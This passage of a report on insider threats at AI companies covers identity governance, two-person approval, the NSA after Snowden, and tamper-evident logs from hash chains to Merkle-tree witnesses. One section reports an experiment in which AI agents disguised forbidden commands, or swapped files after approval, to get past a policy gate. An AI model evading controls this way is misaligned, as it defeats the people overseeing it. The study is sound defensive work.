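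An insider would gain little by misusing an internal model that was barely better than its public counterpart. Delaney and colleagues warn that arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken as models improve. These arguments would weaken further if a model stayed inside the company while its abilities grew, because the public model would fall behind it.

The framework assesses motive using background checks, records of security violations and the number of employees whose behaviour has raised concern. It assesses opportunity by who holds which kind of access, whether the company logs every interaction with the model, and how well the controls hold up when testers play insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service. Arguments from opportunity are strongest when these tests are regular, since controls can fail in unforeseen ways. Delaney and colleagues want developers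 to send this material to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the defences would help an insider get round them. The public would then have to rely on the regulators' judgment.

### What developers promise

In its February report, Anthropic aimed to protect the weights of its more capable models against most criminals, activists and corporate spies, as well as "unsophisticated insiders". The standard excluded sophisticated insiders because defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

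A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Even an engineer of average ability whose job involves those systems counts as sophisticated, so the standard leaves out the legitimate administrators of the weights.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, as rud.is summarises it, again put sophisticated insiders out of scope and added that no developer of the most advanced models was secure against them. Anthropic expects protection to become harder because its models run in more data centres of uneven security and attackers improve faster than defences. Theft of the weights also becomes more attractive as the company closes off legitimate ways of learning from its models' answers. The report lists ten protective controls. Six have caveats, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and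 did not say which controls they apply to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends an industry-wide standard for when AI can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. At that point, even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the safeguards should bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. Its own plan is to collect comprehensive logs of critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. This search would detect abuse but not prevent it.

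### How far can prevention go?

Prevention is still useful because a company can reduce the number of people able to do a particular harm, in some cases enormously. Suppose that one employee in a thousand is malicious. If all 5,000 staff can copy a model's weights, the company should expect five malicious people among them. If it cuts access to 40 people, the expected number falls to 0.04, which means roughly a 1 in 25 chance that the group contains any. Two-person approval would lower the risk further. Limiting access also leaves fewer people to watch and fewer suspects to investigate after a theft.

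Narrowing access helps less with a system prompt. A company can take editing rights from everyone outside the prompt team, but the remaining members need those rights every day and can still misuse them. Narrowing access also leaves fewer people who can repair a fault at night, and fewer who understand the system well enough to notice a colleague's abuse.

The calculation for the weights also assumes that the 40 are no more likely to be malicious than anyone else. That may be reasonable for grudges and greed, but it is much less so for espionage, because a foreign service that wants the weights has a strong incentive to place an agent among the 40 or recruit one of them.

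## How does identity governance limit privileged users?

Identity governance is the work of deciding, approving, reviewing and withdrawing people's access. If a company lets only 40 of its 5,000 staff copy a model's weights, for example, someone has to choose the 40, notice when one changes jobs and close the account when one leaves. Banks and governments practised identity governance long before AI companies existed.

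### One administrator, from hiring to departure

Suppose a company hires an engineer, Ruth, to maintain a chatbot's system prompt. The company has already defined a "prompt editor" role with the permissions the job needs, so her manager requests that role instead of picking permissions one by one, and the owner of the prompt system approves it. This is called role-based access. The role should carry only the permissions her work requires, a principle known as least privilege, so Ruth can edit the prompt but cannot open the model's weights or create accounts. Least privilege is control AC-6 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and it applies to people and to programs acting for them.

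Eighteen months later, Ruth moves to the team that trains the models. She receives the training role but keeps the prompt role, because her old colleagues may still need her help and nobody benefits from removing it. After another move, she can change the prompt, the training data and the tests that look for faults, a combination that nobody would have approved in one request.

Periodic access reviews are meant to catch this. The software might, for example, send each manager a quarterly list of their staff's permissions to confirm or remove. A manager with 12 staff who hold 30 permissions each has 360 decisions to make. Removing a permission that someone needs stops their work the next morning, while confirming an unnecessary one has no visible effect. Many managers will therefore confirm everything without considering each permission.

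Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Under NIST's AC-5, on separation of duties, organisations should identify which duties to divide among different people and set access to match. Identity governance software can refuse to add the prompt approver's role to Ruth's account while she is an editor. It cannot detect that she also controls a contractor's account with the approver's role. A team of two also loses its separation whenever one of them is on holiday.

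Other accounts are shared, such as a server's root account, which can do anything on that machine. If six engineers know the root password, the server's log shows only that root acted. A credential vault is a program that stores such passwords and lends them out. Ruth logs in to the vault under her own name and borrows the root password, and the vault changes it when she has finished. The server's log still shows only root, but the vault's log shows that Ruth had the password between two and three o'clock. Together, the logs point to Ruth as the person who used root in that hour, provided that nobody else had the password then and no earlier borrower had left another way in.

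The company can also grant access only for the length of a task. Suppose Ruth needs the weights for two hours a month. With permanent access, her account could reach them for all of the month's roughly 730 hours, but a two-hour grant cuts that to 0.3% of the month. This protects well against a criminal who steals her password on a random day, but much less against Ruth, who chooses the hours and can finish copying the weights within them.

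A temporary grant of access requires an administrator to state a purpose. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) discusses a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, under which AI agents would declare their intended actions before receiving such a grant. A reviewer could then compare the declaration with what the agent did, and the same comparison works for people.

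Session recording keeps a video of the screen or a list of the commands an administrator types. If 40 administrators each spend two hours a day in recorded sessions, they produce 80 hours of recordings a day, which would take ten people working full time to watch. Managers in government and industry suggest that nobody should spend more than about a third of their working time on such monitoring, because a stream of false alarms dulls attention. Under that limit, the company would need 30 watchers for 40 administrators. In practice, software searches the recordings and people review only the few it flags, so most recordings become useful only after something else has raised suspicion.

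The company keeps an emergency account for urgent faults, and any use of it sets off an alarm and a review the next morning. The alarm loses its value if engineers use the account every week because the normal route is too slow.

When Ruth resigns, the company closes her accounts and changes every password she may know. It can easily miss a key she created for an automated program, or her login to an outside service. Even if the company removes her access promptly, it may be too late, since people often take things before they give notice, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

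| Practice | What it blocks | Evidence it leaves | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-based access and least privilege | Acts outside the job | Who requested the role, who approved it and when | Roles that are too broad; abuse within the job |
| Periodic access review | Use of permissions left over from old jobs | The manager's decision on each permission | Managers who confirm everything unread |
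| Separation of duties | One person completing a sensitive task alone | The names of the people who did each part | Collusion, second accounts, small teams |
| Vaulted credentials | Use of a shared password outside the loan | Who borrowed the password, and when | Two borrowers at once; a second way in, created during a loan |
| Access for the length of a task | Use between tasks, including by a thief | The stated purpose, the start and the end | Abuse during the task |
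| Session recording | Nothing, unless someone watches live | The screen or the commands | Far more hours than anyone can watch |
| Emergency account | Everyday use of emergency powers | The alarm and the later review | Routine use, which dulls the alarm |
| Removal on departure | Return through an old account | The date on which each account closed | Forgotten keys; copying before the resignation |

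The identity administrator runs the software behind all these practices and can defeat every one of them. This person can reset Ruth's password, log in as Ruth and approve a request in her name, and the records will consistently show that Ruth did it. NIST's AU-9 calls for protecting logs and logging tools against unauthorised access, change and deletion. For the identity system, that means keeping its log with someone who cannot grant access.

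### Two-person approval

Most of these practices limit which acts Ruth can perform, or for how long. Two-person approval can also stop an act that falls within her job. Software checks only whether she has permission, but a colleague can ask about her purpose, such as why the prompt now recommends a particular investment firm.

Organisations can involve more than one person in a sensitive task in several ways. In the most expensive arrangement, one person works while another watches, which doubles the labour and tends to irritate staff. Two engineers can instead share a task and swap roles from time to time, like a pilot and co-pilot, so that both do useful work. In banks, one person (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) releases it. Polling stations split the procedure into steps, give each to a different official and let uninvolved observers watch.

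The bank's method suits prompt changes best. Ruth submits the new text, and the software shows a colleague the old and new versions side by side. It publishes the new version only if the colleague approves. The approval must apply to that exact text. Otherwise Ruth could get a harmless edit approved and then swap in another sentence.

The protection from two-person approval depends on the two people being independent. If one employee in a thousand is malicious, independently of the others, the chance that both members of a given pair are malicious is one in a million. But if a malicious employee can choose who approves the request, and finds a willing friend one time in ten, the chance that both people will go along with the abuse rises to one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher.

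Assigning checkers at random restores some of their independence. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has recruited two of the 40 people who may handle the weights. If the two can choose each other as maker and checker, they succeed at the first attempt. If the software draws the checker at random from the other 39 people, it picks the accomplice about 2.6% of the time, and otherwise an honest colleague receives a strange request. The service also cannot know in advance whom else to recruit. However, a checker drawn from a wide pool may not understand the work well enough to object.

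Careless checkers are probably a more common problem than corrupt ones. If a checker reads only one request in five, a malicious change gets through at least 80% of the time. A second, equally careless checker would cut that to 64% if the two worked independently, but each may leave the reading to the other, so that approval becomes a formality. Approving changes in batches has a similar effect.

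The staff time needed for a second person to check administrators' work depends heavily on how the checking is done. A team that makes 20 prompt changes a week, each needing 15 minutes of a colleague's attention, spends five hours a week on checking. Having a second person present for all administrative work would double the staff. Constant observation also reduces people's privacy at work, can lower morale, and may contribute to a valued engineer's decision to leave, though it is seldom the main reason. Some staff welcome it, because a colleague who is watching catches honest mistakes and protects them from false accusations. Companies that pay for these controls compete with others that don't, and publicly known insider attacks are rare enough that customers seldom reward the expense.

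A company can reduce the need to monitor administrators by giving fewer people privileged access. At least one global IT company has replaced most hands-on root work in its data centres with automated systems. An engineer asks a program to restart a server, and the program does only that and logs who asked, what they asked for, and who wrote and reviewed the program. Two people examine the program once instead of watching every restart. Nobody can use it to copy model weights to a laptop because it has no command for that. But an engineer who can rewrite the program gains all the powers it took over, so changes to it need the strictest approval.

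### Dividing duties around an AI agent

Administrators now also delegate work to AI agents, and an agent with an administrator's permissions can do as much damage as the administrator could. Jing's experiment tested whether separation of duties can limit such an agent. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor carries out the actions the gate has allowed, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log.

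Jing's main result comes from 117 of the benchmark's 313 cases. In these, the agent disguised a forbidden command to get it past the controls. With no controls, 98.3% of these attempts got through. A simple gate that read the text of each command let through 43.6%, and the complete four-role design let through 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do outside its own folder, cut this to 7.7%, so the last drop came from confining the agent rather than from dividing the duties.

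The experiment also exposed the swap that Ruth might attempt. In an early version, the gate checked the agent's description of its planned action, so the agent could get approval and then replace the file. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, none of the seven ran. Approvals were also reusable at first, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to use an old one. It blocked all of them once each approval expired after a single use. Testing found these flaws after design review had missed them.

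The deployed system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate allowed all six, but they needed to act in places that the sandbox had closed off, a mismatch that better configuration might remove. When eight programs wrote to the log at once, 31% of the records were lost without any tampering. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

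Merely instructing a model to ask for approval added much less overhead but hardly worked. Three models given that instruction, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, still allowed 78.1% of the explicitly dangerous operations.

These figures come from one computer and one operating system, and the 7.7% relies partly on a simulated sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, 7.6% took effect, but not the ones the simulation had predicted. No human approver took part. The headline figures are based on the assumption that the agent approved its own request whenever the gate referred an action to a human. The experiment is therefore evidence about dividing duties between programs, and it doesn't show how well a tired colleague would check requests. It also relies on an honest administrator, since the engineers who maintain the gate can change its rules.

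A further difficulty is that agents in a group can approve their own requests by routing them through one another, according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. Jing did not test this.

### Snowden and the NSA

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed secret surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). He had worked there as a system administrator for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. The Department of Defense Inspector General later wrote that an NSA contractor in Hawaii had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The NSA had not approved Snowden's use of his access to make the disclosures, so it fits the definition of insider abuse, even though many people regard the disclosures as a public service.

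At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 18 June 2013, the senior Democrat, Dutch Ruppersberger, asked how a systems administrator could "download it and remove it from his workplace undetected" (transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Disclosure of National Security Agency*, 2013). Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the committee that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators with that level of authority in parts of the network. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most were contractors. Alexander attributed this to the outsourcing of the agency's IT about 14 years earlier, according to *NSA Director*, a report by DVIDS, the US military's news service.

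The NSA's remedies were identity governance measures. It considered employing fewer administrators, automating more of their work, and requiring people to work in pairs to open classified documents, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013). Alexander then announced a two-man rule, under which administrators could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and no one could enter a server room alone. He warned that the change would take time, with some 15,000 sites to fix, according to a news report quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*.

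If fully applied, the rule would have made Snowden's copying much harder, because he would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive partner, but it proved hard to apply. By June 2015, the director's deadline, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of 40 new security measures. In an audit dated August 2016, the Inspector General examined seven of the most important measures and judged two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective.

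The agency had applied least privilege by sorting its administrators into tiers with different levels of access. It had only partly implemented two-person control of data centres and machine rooms, and auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Its monitoring software did not cover all administrators.

In the summer of 2013 the NSA tried to reduce its number of privileged users by revoking many users' privileged access and making them reapply with a justification. It counted the people who regained access and reported the result as a reduction, but then let the number rise steadily. The same thing happened with the people allowed to move data on removable media such as USB drives. Nobody could verify either reduction, because the agency had no reliable starting figures. It had counted privileged users on a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had,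 and its list of people who could move data had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who saw two possible explanations. Either somebody at the agency had made the lists unavailable, if they ever properly existed, or an adversary had made them unusable to hide who else could take files. Carelessness seems more likely, but the audit did not explain why the spreadsheet was missing.

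The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and objected that nobody can eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed on that point and accepted that the measures had reduced some of the risk. They said the measures fell short because officials had no plan with milestones, having put speed ahead of working out which risks each measure addressed.

In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The same finding appears in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), nine years after the Snowden leak. Neither report gives the number of rooms affected, so the rule may work well at many sites. Still, the NSA had these problems despite a large budget, a humiliating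 leak and scrutiny from Congress. An AI company that announces two-person approval for its weights should expect to spend years getting it to work everywhere, and outsiders have reason to ask how much of it is in place.

### Who had permission, and what they did

When identity governance works, an investigator can learn that Ruth held the prompt editor's role on a given Sunday, who approved it and when a manager last confirmed it. If the company requires two-person approval, the investigator can also learn which colleague agreed to the change. These records show what she was allowed to do. A session recording may show what she typed, if the company kept one and nobody has edited it.

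A tamper-evident record of the prompt shows what the edit changed and whether anyone has altered the entry since, but not whether anyone had approved the change. An investigator who also has the approval record can find, for instance, that the chatbot ran a different sentence from the one the colleague approved.

Suppose the Sunday editor is also the identity administrator. She gives herself the prompt editor's role at ten to two, changes the prompt at two and removes the role at ten past. On Monday the list of prompt editors is accurate and does not include her. Only the identity system's history shows the twenty-minute grant, and she administers that system. The company therefore has to protect the history of who held which access as carefully as the history of the prompt, in a record that its own administrators cannot rewrite without detection.

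## How does a tamper-evident record work?

A tamper-evident record is a list of entries to which software adds fingerprints, computed with a cryptographic hash function. Fingerprints alone do little to stop the person who runs the log from altering it, so designers have added further protections. With all of them in place, an administrator needs accomplices outside the company to rewrite the history of a system prompt or of who had permission to edit it.

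### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed value such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the log of a chatbot's system prompt has three entries, two of them about Ruth, who edits the prompt. The fingerprints below are invented and four characters long. Real ones from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, are 32 bytes long.

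| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Friday 16:00, account "amir" publishes the approved prompt | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Sunday 02:00, account "ruth" adds a sentence recommending an investment firm | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Monday 06:10, account "ruth" deletes the sentence | b93a | 4f08 |

On Monday Ruth changes entry 2 to say that she corrected a spelling mistake. The new text has the fingerprint 21d5, but entry 3 still contains entry 2's old fingerprint, b93a, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. If the fingerprints were 32 bytes long, she would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ innocent wordings to find one with the old fingerprint, far more than all the world's computers could try.

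### Rewriting the chain or cutting off its end

If Ruth controls the log, she can repair the break. She writes 21d5 into entry 3 and recomputes that entry's own fingerprint, which changes from 4f08 to e6f2, and every link fits again. A longer log would hardly slow her down, because a laptop can recompute a million short entries in seconds.

She could also delete entries 2 and 3. The log would then end on Friday with the fingerprint 7c1e and still pass every check, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

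Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, acknowledge this weakness in their own software, which screens plans for editing the human genome and records each decision in a hash chain. In the published version, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and so could truncate the log or rewrite it from any point. The chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

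Their remedy is to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere else. If a colleague had noted "three entries, 4f08" on Monday morning somewhere Ruth could not reach, both of her tricks would have failed. The software can accept such a note, but its makers do not run an outside store for it.

One version of the chain uses a secret key, so someone who can write to the log's storage but lacks the key cannot recompute the chain. However, the machine that writes the log needs this key for every entry, and an administrator of that machine can usually read the key.

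### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved part of this problem by using each key once and then destroying it. The logging machine and a second, trusted machine begin with the same secret key, A₁. To record entry number j, the logging machine does the following:

1. It computes the chain's new fingerprint, Yⱼ, from the previous fingerprint and the new entry.
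2. It computes Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) and stores it with the entry. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute.
3. It derives the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).
4. It erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine after the third entry, when the only key left on it is A₄. To forge a new version of entry 2, the intruder would need A₂, and could get it from A₄ only by reversing the hash function. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can derive each key in turn and will find that the forged entry's code is wrong when it next receives the log.

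The scheme also reveals truncation. When a log closes normally, the machine writes a final entry and erases the last key. If an intruder cuts the log back to entry 1, the shortened log will lack a valid final entry, because writing one in position 2 also requires A₂.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ and the entry's type. The trusted machine can then give an auditor the keys for some types, such as prompt edits, and withhold the keys for others, such as users' conversations. The auditor can read the selected entries but cannot change them.

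Schneier and Kelsey warn that even with such a scheme, a machine will record whatever an intruder wants once the intruder controls it. Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion, so they recommend keeping the log on media that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

A further limit, which matters more for insiders, is that anyone who has A₁ can forge the whole log. Whoever runs the trusted machine has it, and Ruth could have copied it before the first entry if she has administered the logging machine from the beginning. Crosby and Wallach describe such schemes as promising forward integrity, which protects what an honest machine recorded before someone corrupted it. This helps against an outsider who breaks in on Monday, or an employee who gains access to the logging machine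 later, but not against a log manager who was dishonest all along.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that logging machines store each other's latest fingerprints. If Ruth rewrote her log, a machine that someone else runs would still hold a fingerprint of the old version.

### Merkle trees

Outside copies of the fingerprint are only useful if people can easily check the log against them. With a hash chain, checking entry 2 against the latest fingerprint requires every later entry. In a log of a million entries, that is a lot of data, and much of it may be data the checker shouldn't see.

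A Merkle tree arranges the fingerprints in pairs instead. Suppose a log has eight entries, with fingerprints F1 to F8. The software joins F1 and F2 and computes a fingerprint of the pair, F1–2. It does the same with the other pairs, then with pairs of the resulting fingerprints, until only one remains, called the root.

| Level | Fingerprints |
| --- | --- |
| Root | F1–8 = H(F1–4 ‖ F5–8) |
| Fours | F1–4, F5–8 |
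| Pairs | F1–2, F3–4, F5–6, F7–8 |
| Entries | F1, F2, F3, F4, F5, F6, F7, F8 |

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check Ruth's Sunday edit, which is entry 2. The log's administrator hands over the entry along with F1, F3–4 and F5–8. The auditor computes F2 from the entry, combines it with F1 to get F1–2, combines that with F3–4 to get F1–4, and combines that with F5–8. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log exactly as shown. The auditor needs only three fingerprints from the administrator and does not have to read the other seven entries.

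Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs a proof of 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs 30, or 960 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimated that a classic hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, whereas their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures.

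A *consistency proof* shows that today's log only adds entries to an earlier one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, F1–4, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The administrator sends F5–8, and the auditor checks that combining it with the saved F1–4 gives the new root. If Ruth has altered entry 2 in the meantime, the new root was computed from a different F1–4, and nothing she can send will combine with the saved F1–4 to produce it. The proof is a little longer for sizes that divide less evenly, but for a million entries it never exceeds 21 fingerprints, or 672 bytes.

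Auditors need both inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in some version of the log, and an administrator might have several versions. A consistency proof shows that a later version extends an earlier one without changing it. This design, which Crosby and Wallach call a history tree, does not need a trusted machine. The administrator signs each root, and anyone who has an earlier root can challenge the administrator to prove that the current log is consistent with it.

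The tree also helps a company that must delete old records. Crosby and Wallach label the entries with attributes, so the administrator can remove entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were removed. A company could use this to delete users' conversations after a fixed period and still keep its record of who read them.

### Anchors and witnesses

A consistency proof works only for someone who holds an earlier root. An anchor is a copy of the root in a place that the log's administrator cannot change, such as a customer's server or a regulator's archive. The time between anchors limits how long an abuser has to remove an entry undetected. If Ruth controls the log and the company anchors it every ten minutes, she has at most ten minutes to remove the entry about her two o'clock edit. Once an anchor covers the entry, its removal is detectable.

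A dishonest administrator can still keep two versions of the log, showing the company's auditor one with the Sunday edit and a customer one without it. Each version grows consistently, so it passes every check its viewer makes. This is called a split view, and the auditor and the customer will discover it only if they compare roots.

Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness stores the size and root of the log that it last signed. It signs a new root only if the administrator supplies a correct proof that the new root is consistent with the stored one, and then stores the new size and root instead. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a signature means that, at the given time, the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen had this root. It does not mean that no other version exists. A witness that signs a log for the first time has no earlier root to compare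 it with.

A witness has little work to do. If a log of a million entries sends a root every ten minutes, the proofs add up to less than 100 KB a day, and the witness never needs to see an entry. Witnesses therefore do not judge contents, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. A witness to a log of software updates, for instance, cannot tell whether an update is legitimate, so someone who understands the subject has to read the entries.

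One honest witness can establish that the history it has seen only grew. To rule out a split view, readers should accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. To get two conflicting histories accepted, the administrator needs k signatures on each, and any two groups of k witnesses have at least 2k − n members in common. Honest witnesses never sign conflicting histories, so everyone in the overlap must be dishonest. With five witnesses, the choice of k has these effects:

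| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline without stopping the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring two signatures out of five gives no protection, because the administrator can show one history to two witnesses and another to two others. Four out of five is a reasonable choice for a company that expects an occasional outage.

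This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. The transparency.dev article describes ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small devices held by trusted custodians. A single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the article counts it as one "reputational unit" and calls for more operators. Because all 15 devices run one team's software, their signatures provide less assurance than four from unrelated organisations.

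Software can also miscount confirmations from logs. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes a program that checks software signatures. An organisation could configure the program to require confirmation from several logs, but the program did not check that the confirmations came from different logs, so one compromised log could meet the whole requirement. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.2.0.

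For a company's own log, the witness could be its external auditor, an insurer or a large customer. The Internet-Draft *CLL* (2026), a proposed technical standard, defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that checks each signed root against earlier ones and either keeps or countersigns it. Under this definition, a colleague in another department would not count. They might still stop Ruth, but not an executive with authority over both of them.

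### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of these techniques concerns websites rather than AI. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Organisations called certification authorities issue the certificates. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, compares the arrangement to "a castle with 150 doors", because any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site.

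A certification authority is in much the same position as an administrator. A browser can check that the authority has the power to issue certificates, but not that the site's owner asked for a particular certificate. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, forged a certificate for Google's sites and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google engineers responded in 2013 with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees.

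An authority submits each new certificate to a log and receives a signed promise that the log will include it. Under the policy for Google's Chrome browser, the log must do so within 24 hours. Chrome, Safari and Firefox accept only certificates that come with such promises, typically from at least two logs with different operators. Programs called monitors continuously copy the logs, check that nothing has disappeared and look for suspicious certificates. By April 2025 the logs had recorded more than 17 billion certificates. The monitoring firm SSLMate keeps a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every log, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*.

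The logs let a site's owner find out about a false certificate, but they do not stop anyone from issuing one. Usually only the owner can recognise that a certificate is false, because only the owner knows which certificates it requested.

Public logs can expose wrongly issued certificates, but a case from 2025 shows that this can take a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare had not requested any of them. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It had put the certificates in the public logs, where anyone could have seen them from the start, but eighteen months passed before someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025.

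Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains the delay and admits that the company "failed three times" to protect its own address, although it runs some of the logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, it had not filtered out the many routine certificates, and because of the resulting noise it had not switched the alerts on for every domain. Even after the forum post, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before a message on a public mailing list got their attention on 3 September.

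Within two hours, Cloudflare had declared an incident and told Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina's certificates by default. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes of issuing them, and it revoked the other three the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate it, but it couldn't rule this out. Cloudflare has since changed its alerts to leave out the certificates it manages itself, according to its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

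The discovery also depended on luck, as Cloudflare admits. Unlike browsers, most programs that use its lookup service accept unlogged certificates, so Fina could have left the certificates it issued out of the logs without causing an obvious fault. DigiCert (2026), another certificate authority, reports that Chrome's rules required authorities to log all certificates by 15 June 2026. But Chrome did not trust Fina by default, so such a rule would probably not have bound it. A company that wants a complete log needs some equivalent of browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates. Its chatbot could, for example, refuse to load a system prompt that comes without proof of logging.

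Certificate Transparency also shows that split views are hard to exclude in practice. The 2013 specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper), said that Merkle trees "avoid the need to blindly trust logs", since people could compare roots and detect a log that showed them different things. The revised specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), withdrew that claim. It concedes that a misbehaving log can get round the auditing by showing clients inconsistent views, and that each log therefore has to be treated as a trusted third party. Comparing roots would still reveal the inconsistency, but the specification provided no mechanism for doing so, which is what witnesses do.

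Browser makers limit the danger by accepting only logs that meet strict conditions. A single bit flipped by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray has been enough to disqualify a log. In April 2025, just six organisations ran logs that met the conditions.

### What a blockchain adds

A log can be anchored in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and extend by an agreed procedure, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log for AI agents that groups events into batches of 100 and writes one 32-byte fingerprint per batch to a public blockchain, while the events stay with the company. They put the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 events, or about a quarter of a cent per batch. At that price, a company that anchored its log every ten minutes would spend about $120 a year.

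They compared this with other places to put an anchor, including a transparency log and a timestamping authority, a service that signs a fingerprint along with the time. All the alternatives require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A public blockchain lets two companies without such an agreement settle a dispute over what one company's agent did to the other. The researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They think a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if a company and its auditor have already agreed on an intermediary.

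Most abuse by administrators falls into those last two groups. The company, its auditor, its customers and its regulator know one another and can name four or five witnesses in advance. A public blockchain is more useful where the record's reader is unknown or would reject any witness the company chose. After the night-time change to Grok's prompt, for instance, sceptical members of the public might not have accepted witnesses that xAI appointed.

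A blockchain that the company runs itself adds little protection. In *Verity*, Srivastava, Atre and colleagues (2019) stored fingerprints of database rows on a blockchain with a known set of participants, so that a query would expose any row that a database administrator had secretly altered. They assume that the participants are not exactly the same people as the administrators, or at least that they do not all conspire. If Ruth's department runs every participating computer, it can rewrite the blockchain as easily as an ordinary log.

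Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a blockchain guarantees only the existence of the fingerprint. Somebody must still keep the entries and be willing to produce them. Readers also have to know which blockchain account belongs to the company, since otherwise an abuser could anchor a false history from another account.

### The exact guarantee

Suppose an independent party holds the root of a log's first n entries, and the log has since grown. If the administrator can supply a valid consistency proof from that root to the current one, the first n entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the administrator cannot, that history has been altered. Both conclusions depend on several assumptions.

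| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can find two different texts with the same fingerprint | A forged entry could replace a genuine one without changing the root |
| Nobody has stolen the signing keys of the log or the witnesses | A thief could sign a second history |
| The entry was in the log when the party received the root | The guarantee does not cover it |
| The holder of the root is independent of the administrators, and enough witnesses are honest | The administrators could replace the root or maintain a split view |
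| Readers know the log's genuine name and public key | An administrator could present a different log |
| Somebody asks for the proofs and checks them | Tampering goes unnoticed |
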